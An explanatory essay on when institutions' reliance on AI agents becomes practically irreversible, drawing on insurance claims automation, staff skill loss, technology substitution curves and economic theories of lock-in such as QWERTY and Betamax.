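# When the Use of AI Agents in Institutions Becomes Practically Irreversible

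## What would make the use of AI agents practically irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks with several steps. It may open a customer's file, look something up in another system, fill in a form and send a letter. Companies, public agencies, schools and armies are building agents into work that people used to do. Some will later want to remove them because a supplier raises its prices, the agents make expensive mistakes, or a new law forbids their use. A rollback is any deliberate withdrawal of an AI system from work it has been doing.

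The use of an agent becomes practically irreversible when a rollback would cost more or take longer than the institution can bear. This can happen even though a rollback is nearly always technically possible, since an administrator can close the agent's accounts in an afternoon. The limits on cost and time differ between institutions. For example, a large insurer may suffer only embarrassment from a backlog that would ruin a small one.

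### A claims office over two years

An imaginary insurer employs 90 handlers in its claims office. A storm cuts the power to a suburb, and households claim for spoiled food. A handler reads each claim, checks that the policy covers spoilage, confirms that there was a storm, looks for signs of fraud, works out the payment and writes to the customer.

Agents have done most of this work for the insurer Allianz in Australia since July 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the system, Project Nemo, as seven agents. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Others check coverage, compare the claim with weather data, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises the decisions for a person, who decides on the payment. The agents take less than five minutes. For claims under 500 Australian dollars,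 the whole process now takes less than a day, down from about seven days, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

In the first weeks, the imaginary insurer could easily remove such a system, because its handlers still know the work and the manual still describes it. Over the next two years, the office adapts to the agent.

The use of AI agents becomes harder to reverse as the staff who could take the work back leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* lists 389,700 US jobs in these occupations in 2025 and projects about 21,600 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. At that rate, between 5 and 6 percent a year, an office that stopped hiring would lose about a tenth of its claims handlers in two years. Deliberate cuts reduce staff faster. Alan Schnitzer, chief executive of the US insurer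 Travelers, told analysts in January 2026 that the company's claim call centres had a third fewer staff and that it would merge four centres into two (Carrier Management, 2026). Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, a travel insurance and assistance company with more than 22,000 employees, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions, partly through early retirement. Early retirement makes a later rollback harder because it tends to remove the people who would have trained any replacements.

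The office also rewrites its procedures manual to explain how to handle the cases that the agent passes on to staff, and drops the instructions for checking a storm date by hand. Other software comes to depend on the agent's output. According to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the model, Travelers connected its telephone claims agent to its claims infrastructure, its internal tools and the systems that coordinate them.

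Notes on customers, half-finished claims and the grounds for past decisions also move into a store that the agent reads and no handler has ever used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, uses "rollback" in the narrower software sense of correcting a stored fact, repairing a partly completed workflow, or undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It ranks rollback as the rarest capability in these systems and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still. An insurer that removes its agent may therefore be left with thousands of open claims and no way to tell which decisions relied on a bad record.

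### Three forms of withdrawal

How hard it is to go back depends on how far back the insurer means to go.

Replacing the supplier means swapping one company's model for another's. The work stays automated, so the office hires no handlers. Engineers connect the new model to the policy and payment systems, convert the stored records and test the result on old claims. Allianz built Nemo in under 100 days, and Travelers expanded its telephone agent from eight states to the whole country within two months, so a replacement for one narrow task plausibly takes months. Both figures come from companies promoting their own projects, and neither project had to convert a predecessor's records.

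Withdrawing AI from one task means giving that task back to people or to older software while AI stays in use elsewhere. If the insurer wanted people to answer the telephone again, it would need fallback capacity, meaning trained people, records and older systems that could take over the work. Travelers has kept some. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) reports that customers who reach its agent can ask for a live specialist at any point. But Schnitzer announced the smaller call centres only days after the telephone agent went live, so earlier automation must account for most of the reduction. If Travelers switched the agent off, the calls would go to a workforce sized for a company whose customers file most claims online. That workforce may well be enough on an ordinary day, but this is much less certain after a catastrophe, which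 can bring more than 100,000 claims in days.

To go back to working without any AI, an institution needs people who can do the work, and hiring and training them takes time even when it has the money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that new claims handlers start on small claims under an experienced worker. Training for car-damage appraisers may last several months, and some states require a course or a licensing exam. In Australia, Allianz automated small claims first, so the agent takes over the work on which new handlers would learn.

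The time needed to rebuild the staff depends on how many veterans can train beginners, as some invented but plausible numbers show. After two years the imaginary office has 50 handlers left and needs 40 more to work without AI. One veteran can train two beginners at a time, and training takes six months. If the office can spare ten veterans, it trains 20 people every half-year and finishes in one year. If early retirement has left only four veterans to spare, it trains eight every half-year and needs two and a half years. If the insurer can survive 18 months of slow claims before customers and regulators desert it, its use of AI is reversible with ten veterans but practically irreversible with four, even though the headcount and the agent's share of the work are the same in both cases.

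*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models what happens to an organisation's expertise as AI replaces groups of its staff. It also derives the time needed to rebuild that expertise from how much skill remains. Savings on wages rise in every variant of the model, whether or not the supply of trained people survives, so the insurer's accounts would not show the difference.

### Adoption share and depth of integration

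Depth of integration is how much of an organisation's work would stop or degrade if a technology were removed. Public debate about dependence on AI usually focuses instead on adoption share, the fraction of organisations, workers or tasks that use the technology.

European insurers have widely adopted generative AI, a broader category than agents, but most could probably drop it next month without their customers noticing. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, 65 percent of them have implemented generative AI and another 23 percent plan to within three years. Most applications are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64 percent of the use cases serve internal work such as document analysis and coding.

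Allianz reports that its pet insurance business in Germany processed 49.7 percent of its claims in 2025 with no human involvement. If it switched that system off, the number of claims needing a person would immediately roughly double, though the hours of work would rise by less because the automated claims are the simple ones. In an industry survey, this business and an insurer with one pilot project each count as one adopter, even though this business depends on automation much more.

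How hard a system is to remove depends both on how much work people must take over, which is what depth measures, and on whether anyone can still do that work. A deeply integrated system can be easier to remove than a shallower one if staff can still do its work and the shallower system's only experts have retired. The German business still has claims experts who receive the uncertain cases, and Allianz says that it manages each AI use case through to decommissioning when needed.

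### Two reasons for not going back

An insurer might keep an AI agent for ten years simply because it does the job better or more cheaply, so long use alone does not show that the insurer could not remove the agent. A useful test is whether the insurer would go back if doing so took no money or effort.

Let *a* be the yearly cost of having the agent do the work, including its mistakes, *h* the yearly cost of having people do it, *S* the one-off cost of going back to human work, and *n* the number of years over which the insurer plans. Going back saves money when *n*(*a* − *h*) is greater than *S*. If *a* is below *h*, the insurer keeps the agent because it costs less, whatever *S* is. If *a* is above *h* but the savings over *n* years are less than *S*, the insurer would prefer human work but keeps the agent because of *S*, which economists call a switching cost.

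The distinction matters for reading a theoretical result with "irreversibility" in its name, from *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026). The paper models an organisation that gives each task to the person or AI agent with the lower risk-adjusted cost. A person's cost is *C* + λ*R*, where *C* is the running cost, *R* the risk of errors and other failures, and λ the weight the organisation puts on risk. An AI agent's cost is *C′* + λ*R′*, where *R′* includes unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. Moving a small share δ of a task from the person to the agent changes the total cost by δ[(*C′* + λ*R′*) − (*C* + λ*R*)], so the move lowers costs exactly when the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower.

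A corollary, "Irreversibility of Automation", adds that once the agent has become cheaper, the cost-minimising allocation never returns the task to that person. It holds four things in place:

- the risk-adjusted cost of human work does not change;
- the constraints on the organisation, such as a required minimum of human work, do not change;
- the risk-adjusted cost of the AI never rises;
- switching costs are negligible.

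Under these conditions the conclusion follows almost immediately, because an agent that is cheaper today stays cheaper. This kind of irreversibility is unusual because the organisation could go back at any time at no cost, but has no reason to. Banerjee and Singh later call adoption "path-dependent" based on this corollary. That seems wrong, because the best allocation in their model depends only on current costs, and the whole task would return to humans if the agent's cost rose above the human cost. They do write that "irreversibility is not absolute" and that a reversion could result from better-skilled people, higher AI risk, new regulation, or switching costs that are no longer negligible. The last is strange, because switching costs would normally discourage an organisation from going back.

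In practice, some of the model's conditions are more fragile than others. Banerjee and Singh cite data showing that the price of running language models has fallen fast, if unevenly. This supports the assumption about AI costs only as far as prices are concerned, since legal exposure and reputation can worsen in a day. For the claims office, the least realistic assumption is that the cost of human work stays fixed. As handlers leave, the insurer would have to recruit and train new ones before it could have the old work done at the old cost, so *S* grows every year, even while nobody is considering a return to human handlers. An insurer that keeps its agent because the agent is better can therefore lose the ability to remove it, and will find out only when a price rise, a failure or a court order gives it a reason to try.

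Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, reported that job cuts in insurance were intensifying while it remained unclear whether the technology spending was delivering what firms expected. By cutting jobs before they know whether the spending will pay off, these firms make it more expensive to return to human staff if it doesn't.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

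People who say that AI adoption will pass a point of no return may have any of three different points in mind.

One possible threshold is the midpoint of an adoption curve. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with growth fastest at the midpoint, when half of the eventual users have adopted. But the speed of adoption doesn't show whether it can be reversed. Half of all insurers could be using agents while still employing their full staff of claims handlers.

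Another possible answer is critical mass, the share of adoption beyond which adoption sustains itself, for instance because each team copies its neighbours. This explains why use keeps growing without a further push, but not how difficult or expensive it would be to withdraw the agents deliberately.

The use of AI becomes irreversible only when people can no longer return to working without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) separates this point from critical mass in a model of people who work either with their own skill or with AI. An expert's work is worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth a fixed benefit *b*. People tend to copy more successful peers, and their skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1, the adoption threshold. A population that has come to rely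 on AI goes back only if *b* is below a return threshold, which is 0.32 at the model's default rates of learning and switching. At *b* = 0.6, a population that has lost its skill therefore keeps using AI, even though AI-assisted work is worth 40 percent less than expert work and experts would not have adopted it.

In the same model, critical mass is an unstable mix of users and non-users. Above that adoption share, AI use tends to spread to everyone, and below it, AI use tends to die out. The critical share falls almost linearly as *b* rises between the two thresholds, and is about 59 percent when *b* is 0.6 and about 15 percent when *b* is 0.9. These figures are only a rough guide. Lambiotte shows that two populations with the same adoption share and average skill can end in opposite states, depending on whether skill is concentrated among the people who still work without AI or among those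 who use it.

Unlike this population, a claims office has a director, who can order every handler to stop using the agent on the same morning. The office then doesn't have to wait for people to copy one another, but the handlers are no more skilled the next day. The model also has no budget or deadline, so its return threshold marks where people stop going back of their own accord, which is not quite the same as what an institution can withstand. The value 0.32 should not be applied to any real office. A related model, in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), has thresholds that are much closer together, at about 0.96 for adoption and 0.79 for return. In both models the return threshold is below the adoption threshold, a dependence on history known as hysteresis. Where it holds, an AI system can stay in use even after it becomes so much worse than the work it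 replaced that it would not have been adopted in that state.

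## Do past technology substitutions show a point of no return?

In steel, soap and house paint, one technology replaced another, as may now be happening in claims handling, and some of the records cover half a century or more. If technologies become impossible to displace once they reach some level of adoption, it should be visible in these records.

*A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) presents the best-known model of technology substitution, in which a new technology replaces an old one along an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

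### The equation

Let *f* be the new technology's share of the market, so that the old technology has 1 − *f*. The model is

*f*/(1 − *f*) = exp(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *t* is the time in years, *t*₀ is the time when the new technology has half the market, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the ratio of new to old grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀), so on a logarithmic scale the ratio follows a straight line with slope *r*. The model appeals to forecasters because two data points fix the line, which is then easy to extend.

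Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the number of years the new technology needs to go from a 10 percent share to a 90 percent share. The ratio of new to old is 1/9 at 10 percent and 9 at 90 percent, so the ratio must grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the takeover time is about 4.39/*r*, where *r* is the ratio's exponential growth rate per year.

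Suppose AI agents take over small insurance claims with a takeover time of ten years. Then *r* is 0.439, and the ratio grows by about 55 percent a year. When agents handle 5 percent of claims, the ratio is 1/19 and must grow 19-fold before agents handle half. That takes ln(19)/0.439, or about 6.7 years.

Fisher and Pry fitted the model to 17 substitutions. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) lists them with their dates. Detergents replaced soap in Japan the fastest, with a takeover time of 8.25 years. The takeover time was 10.5 years for basic oxygen furnaces replacing open-hearth steelmaking, 56 years for margarine replacing butter, and 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. When Fisher and Pry rescaled time so that every takeover had the same length, the data fell close to a single line. Rubber was the main exception,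 because of the large effort to promote synthetic rubber during the Second World War.

### The few-percent postulate

The closest thing to a point of no return in this literature is an assumption that *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) attributes to Fisher and Pry. They postulated that once a substitution has progressed "as far as a few percent", it will run to completion along a logistic curve.

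The equation has no threshold at a few percent. As long as *r* is positive and constant, the share climbs towards 100 percent from any starting point, even a hundredth of a percent. The postulate is a rule of thumb for when a forecaster can trust the line. Peterka and Fleck write that Fisher and Pry "asserted" their growth rule as a basic assumption, and ask how anyone could justify it.

Testing the postulate would require collecting technologies that had reached a few percent, following all of them, and counting how many went on to take the whole market. The 17 cases don't provide that test, and most of the substitutions weren't complete. According to the fitted dates, only six had clearly passed 90 percent by 1970, and ten would not do so until after 1971. The fitted line for plastics replacing metal in cars was at about 6 percent in 1971 and reached its midpoint in 1981, but cars are still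 mostly metal.

All 17 cases had taken off, or looked as if they would. Selecting cases this way may make the postulate look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 new products reach 5 percent of their markets, after which 40 take over and 60 stall or fade. A researcher who looks for histories of one product replacing another will mostly find the 40. The postulate will then seem to hold without exception, even though it failed for 60 of the 100 products.

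Some new technologies do fail. *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) argues that a technology fails if it is too inefficient when it enters the market, unless it finds a niche where buyers will pay a high price. Plastics, for example, replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell before competing with glass and metal. *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* (Spinrad, 1980) mentions many favourable technologies that never spread widely because they stayed "unfashionable". Neither paper reports what market share the failed technologies reached, so these examples show that the sample is selective but not how often the postulate is wrong.

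Robinson's model contains a cost threshold, which is a form of critical mass rather than a point of no return. If a new technology starts out cheap enough relative to the old one, producing it builds experience that cuts costs, and its growth becomes self-sustaining.

Early market shares are also hard to interpret. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observe that new energy sources often spread quickly at first with outside funding, then slow down at around 2 or 3 percent of the market, when they have to support themselves financially. Natural gas sometimes kept its early pace up to 10 percent, but oil stayed near 1 percent of Germany's commercial energy for half a century before it began to grow rapidly. They take this as further evidence that logistic growth begins only after a source reaches a few percent. But if every stall below that level is treated as a substitution that hasn't started, no such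 stall can count against the postulate.

### Forecasts for coal and nuclear power

The model's most ambitious application was to the world's energy supply. Marchetti began this work with *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975) at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna.

More than two energy sources compete, and their shares must add up to 100 percent, which several independent logistic curves generally won't. Marchetti and Nakicenovic let each source grow logistically, peak and then decline logistically. At any time, the oldest source that is still growing gets whatever share the others leave. They also assume that newcomers do not affect sources already in decline, which "fade away steadily". A declining fuel can therefore never recover in their equations, but they assumed this point of no return rather than finding it in the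 data.

The curves still fit the data well. Marchetti and Nakicenovic analyzed about 300 examples from 60 data sets. In one test, they used only world data from 1900 to 1920, and the curves stayed close to each energy source's actual share until 1970, through a depression and a world war. The error for natural gas in 1970 was about 7 percentage points. They found that a new source needed about a century to go from 1 to 50 percent of world energy, and wrote that the system seemed to have "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

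Even these data did not show substitutions running to completion. World energy sources peaked at 60 to 70 percent at most, because a successor arrived before they could take the whole market. And from the mid-1980s the shares almost stopped moving. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's forecasts for the end of the century with the outcome:

| Source | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
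|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |

The idea of irreversible decline failed worst for coal. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had predicted a "relatively rapid phaseout", but coal kept about a quarter of the market. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) uses data up to 2020 to project a share of about 27 percent for 2022. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also expected oil to have virtually disappeared from West Germany's energy supply by 2000 and wondered what cars would run on, but German cars still ran on petrol and diesel that year.

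The nuclear forecast failed in a different way. Nuclear power had only about 2 percent of world energy in 1977, too little to show its long-term growth rate, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose a cautious figure of 6 percent for 2000, with 10 percent as an alternative. By most counts, the actual share around 2000 was roughly 6 percent, matching the cautious forecast. But the share was supposed to keep rising. At the pace of earlier fuels, it would have grown from 6 percent to about 14 percent by 2020. Instead it peaked and fell, and Modis puts it at about 4 percent. Contrary to the postulate, nuclear power declined after passing a few percent.

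### Early data do not fix the ceiling

In the Fisher-Pry equation, the new technology's share always approaches 100 percent. A more general logistic curve, *S*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), allows a lower ceiling. Here *S* is the share at time *t*, *M* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is now the time at which the share reaches half of *M*. Early in the process, *S* is close to *M* exp(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is exponential growth. At that stage, a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives almost the same shares as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

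Two hypothetical technologies both start at 1 percent of the market with *r* = 0.439, as in the claims example. One will eventually take the whole market, and the other will stop at 20 percent. After two years they have 2.4 and 2.2 percent, and after four years 5.5 and 4.7 percent. If the measurements can be wrong by a tenth in either direction, nobody could reliably tell the two apart at that stage. After ten years, the first has 45 percent and the second 16. Under the postulate, the outcome is already settled at a few percent, but the data from that stage contain almost no information about what it will be.

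Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the size of this problem by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives an example from the results. When the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20 percent in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. The final level of a substitution therefore can't be predicted precisely even halfway through, and predictions based on only the first few percent are far less certain.

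Modis adds that curve-fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. He tried to correct for this in his own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates, but it was still 18 percent too low after ten years. Forecasters who follow Fisher and Pry can therefore overestimate growth, because they assume that the new technology will completely replace the old one, while those who estimate the ceiling from the data will often conclude too early that growth is about to stop.

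An energy source's share of the world total can stop growing far below 100 percent. Modis finds that hydroelectric power has kept a fairly stable share, now about 7 percent, and that natural gas has gained share only slowly. He expects three groups (coal with oil, natural gas, and renewables such as wind and solar) to have about 30 percent each by 2050, so none would have replaced the others by then.

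### How defenders answer

Defenders of S-curves reply that the forecasts hold only under natural circumstances. Modis (2007) defines these as all the types of events that happened during the period the data cover. If rivals often launched powerful new products in that period, another launch is a natural circumstance and doesn't invalidate the forecast, but a nuclear war would.

This answer is sensible for a marketing manager who worries about competitors, but much less convincing for energy. The world data ran from 1860 to 1974 and included two world wars, a depression and an oil crisis, so it is hard to think of anything in the following decades that was new in kind and large enough to explain the failure. And if we treat every lasting failure as proof that circumstances were not natural, no outcome could count against the theory. Modis concedes in his 2024 update that Marchetti's picture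 is "unquestionably no longer valid". He also recalls Fisher and Pry's warning that some substitutions may stop short because of "locked" market segments, so their own view was apparently more careful than the postulate that others took from them.

Another response is to redraw the categories. Devezas and colleagues combine oil with natural gas and treat gains in energy efficiency as a fuel. If a fuel supplies 45 percent of energy and efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.5, they credit the fuel with 30 percent and efficiency with the other 15. Modis instead combines oil with coal, because both pollute heavily. Both changes restore more or less regular logistic curves, even though they group oil differently.

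I give such fits little weight, because a researcher who can choose the groups after seeing the data has a good chance of finding straight lines.

Anyone plotting AI adoption faces a similar choice, because the curve depends on whether chatbots and agents count as the same technology.

The defenders' best argument is that other forecasts were worse. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, an official US forecast put the country's nuclear capacity in 2000 at 1,200 gigawatts, and the actual figure was 98. Marchetti and Nakicenovic were right to distrust official plans of this kind. Their method was a useful check on enthusiasm about a young technology, even though they could not use it to predict where nuclear power would stop growing.

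### Can the curve run backwards?

Fisher and Pry did not explain why the ratio of new to old should grow at a constant rate. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, derived this from economics by assuming that an established technology pays for its own expansion. In Spinrad's notation, the basic equation is

α d*P*/d*t* = *P*(*p* − *c*)

where *P* is the technology's production capacity, *p* the price of the product, *c* the cost of making one unit and α the investment needed for each extra unit of capacity. The left side is what the industry spends on new capacity, and the right side is what it earns from existing capacity.

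Suppose that the old and new technologies sell at the same price and need the same investment α. Subtracting the old technology's growth rate from the new one's removes the price and leaves

*r* = (*c*(old) − *c*(new))/α

If the new technology saves 20 dollars a year on each unit and a unit of capacity costs 200 dollars, *r* is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. If capacity costs 50 dollars, *r* is 0.4 and the takeover time is 11 years.

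The formula also covers a return to the old technology. If the new technology becomes more expensive than the old one, *r* turns negative and the market moves back along the same curve. With *r* at −0.1, the new technology's share would fall from 90 to 50 percent in 22 years. A fall from 99 to 50 percent would take 46 years, because the old industry would have to regrow from a much smaller base. A later return is slower, but the delay increases smoothly, and there is no share at which a return becomes impossible. The model also has no hysteresis, since the market reverses as soon as the old technology becomes cheaper.

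Spinrad objects that Peterka's assumptions suit a centrally planned economy, because they let no capital flow into or out of the industry, but his own versions for market economies have the same mathematical form. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978), Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues suggest that planners could use taxes and prices to control a substitution.

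One of Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions, margarine for butter, later reversed. Between 1942 and 1972, the US supply of margarine rose from 2.9 to 11.1 pounds per person while butter fell from 16.4 to 5.0, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Margarine's share of the two by weight rose from 15 to 69 percent. Fisher and Pry's curve, with its midpoint in 1957, implies a share of about 98 percent by 2005. But margarine began to decline in the late 1970s, and in 2005 butter overtook it for the first time since 1957, according to department data reported by Webber (2014) in *Charts*. Webber notes that supermarket sales gave a different picture, so the date of the crossover depends on the measure. By 2024 butter consumption had risen to 6.8 pounds per person, according to Dairy Foods.

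The Economic Research Service links part of butter's recovery to worries about trans fats in margarine. Dairies had never stopped making butter, so shoppers could switch back just by buying a different packet.

In most of the other cases, buyers probably had no such reason to go back, because the new product stayed cheaper or better. Some would have found going back much harder than butter buyers did. Open-hearth furnaces replaced the Bessemer process in steelmaking with a midpoint in 1907 and a takeover time of 42 years, so on the fitted curve the Bessemer share fell below 1 percent in about 1951. A steelmaker returning to the Bessemer process after that might have had to build new converters and train crews to run them. The Fisher-Pry equation describes the spread of both margarine and open-hearth steel with two parameters, *r* and *t*₀, and neither measures how hard it would be to go back.

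## How does lock-in work, and when does the theory fail?

In Peterka's substitution model, the market moves towards the cheaper technology, however many people use the other one. Theories of lock-in consider cases where each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. An early lead can then decide which technology survives, even if the other one is better. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how often this happens.

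### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1983) sets out the standard model of lock-in, which appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Nobody knows the order in which they will arrive, so the next buyer is equally likely to prefer either one.

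A technology's value to a buyer rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. For a buyer who naturally prefers B, technology A is worth *a* + *s n*(A) and technology B is worth *b* + *s n*(B). Here *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, *s* is the value that each of them adds, and *b* is greater than *a*. This buyer chooses A anyway when

*n*(A) − *n*(B) > (*b* − *a*)/*s*

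If a buyer prefers B by 5 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, the buyer chooses A once A leads by more than 10 adopters (5 ÷ 0.5). The other buyers already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. If those other buyers prefer A by 5 units, the market locks in to B in the same way once B leads by 11. Until one product leads by 11, the lead changes by one with each purchase, and it takes 121 purchases on average for either product to get that far ahead.

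The threshold in this model is a lead over a rival, so no particular market share marks the point at which the market locks in. A lead of 11 could mean 16 adopters against 5, which gives A 76 percent of the market, or 506 against 495, which gives it barely more than half.

Chance decides the winner, but tastes affect the odds. If A's supporters preferred it by 10 units instead of 5, they would keep choosing A until B led by more than 20, and A would win about two times in three.

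Reversing lock-in also costs more as the lead grows. A subsidy of just over 1 unit persuades a buyer who likes B to choose B when A is 12 ahead, but the subsidy has to exceed 45 when A is 100 ahead. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the start, because a small subsidy after lock-in has no effect.

The result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If each technology stopped improving after its eighth adopter, other people's choices would add at most 4 units to its value, too little to outweigh a preference worth 5, and both technologies would survive. Differences in buyers' circumstances can also keep a market divided. In Arthur's example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

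In Arthur's model, lock-in means that new buyers stop choosing the rival technology. Buyers never remove what they have adopted, so the model doesn't measure what an existing user would pay to leave. Arthur adds that the most common real case fits none of his models. People adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. The claims office with 50 handlers left is much closer to this case than to the model.

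### What holds an organisation in place

Four things can keep an organisation with a technology, and they matter to different degrees for AI agents.

Network effects make a technology more valuable to each user as others join. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on EH.Net, gives the example of railways, which gain from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. Network effects are probably weak for an agent that handles spoiled-food claims, because it doesn't calculate payments any better when another insurer uses the same model. The effects would be stronger if insurers' agents began to settle claims directly with each other.

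Switching costs matter more. Suppose an insurer plans three years ahead and would have to spend 600,000 dollars to replace the supplier of its agent. The current supplier can then charge up to 200,000 dollars a year more than an equally good rival before the insurer gains by leaving. Rivals may therefore offer large discounts to win a customer they can overcharge later. An insurer that expects this can bargain for a low initial price and may lose little overall. An insurer loses more if it underestimates the switching cost when it signs the contract, or if the cost grows afterwards.

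Specialised investments are worth little with any other technology. For an agent, they include connections to the policy system, tests, and instructions written to suit one model's behaviour. Much of this would still be useful with another company's model, but very little of it would help a person handle a claim.

Learned routines outlast any one AI model. The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment. An office that uses agents has routines for deciding which cases go to staff and who checks the results. These routines make it easier to change suppliers, because a new agent can take over the old one's role. But they make it harder to return to human work, as does any loss of skill among the staff.

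### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the problem. Mechanics at the gun maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

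QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and some rival designs had no type arms that could jam. One rival keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, which are enough to write over 70 percent of English words. Even so, the main makers of typewriters without type arms began offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

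David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keys more cheaply than typists could retrain, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. David concludes that the industry standardised too early on "the wrong system".

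His evidence that it was wrong comes from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932. The gain in efficiency reportedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. It cites three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent on average, whereas Apple's advertising in the 1980s promised 20 to 40 percent.

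Whether staying with QWERTY is a mistake depends on how much faster people type with Dvorak. Suppose retraining takes 100 paid hours. A typist who becomes 30 percent faster recovers that time after about 333 hours of typing. With a 5 percent gain, it takes 2,000 hours, or more than two years for someone who types four hours a day. An employer whose typists often leave within two years would be right to keep QWERTY, even if Dvorak is slightly better.

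### Three degrees of path dependence

A process is path dependent if earlier choices affect which outcomes are possible or likely later. Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that writers on lock-in use the term for three very different claims.

First-degree path dependence means that a choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, an insurer might pick one of two equally good AI suppliers and stay with it for ten years because switching would cost money.

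In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. If a court ruling in 2029 made automated claims decisions very expensive, an insurer that had adopted agents in 2026 might regret doing so. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count this as inefficient, because the insurer had no better option given what people knew in 2026.

In a third-degree case, people did not take a better option that was feasible and that somebody knew or could have known about. Only this degree involves an error they could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a change when judging whether there was an error. If everyone would gain from a new keyboard but getting everyone to agree would cost more than the gain, they do not regard keeping the old one as a mistake.

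These categories are useful, but they were made for judging efficiency and do not measure how hard it is to go back. Not knowing the future also excuses an insurer less than the second-degree category suggests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the insurer will have to withdraw its agents, which would cost 20 million dollars without fallback capacity and 5 million with it. Fallback capacity then saves 1.5 million on average. If the capacity costs 1 million and the insurer knows these figures, going without it is a third-degree error from the start, even though nobody can predict whether the withdrawal will happen.

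Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. They discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 units from technology A and only 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. If nobody intervenes, the first adopter picks A and everyone follows. But a company that owned B could pay early adopters a little over 6 units each and recover the money from later ones.

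Liebowitz and Margolis offer the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS, as a real example. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS had a larger cassette and therefore a longer playing time, and several companies backed it. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had 12 percent of the world market. Arthur had cited the contest as a possible case of the worse format winning. On the evidence Liebowitz and Margolis present, picture quality was about equal and buyers wanted the longer tapes, so Betamax's early lead did not lock them in.

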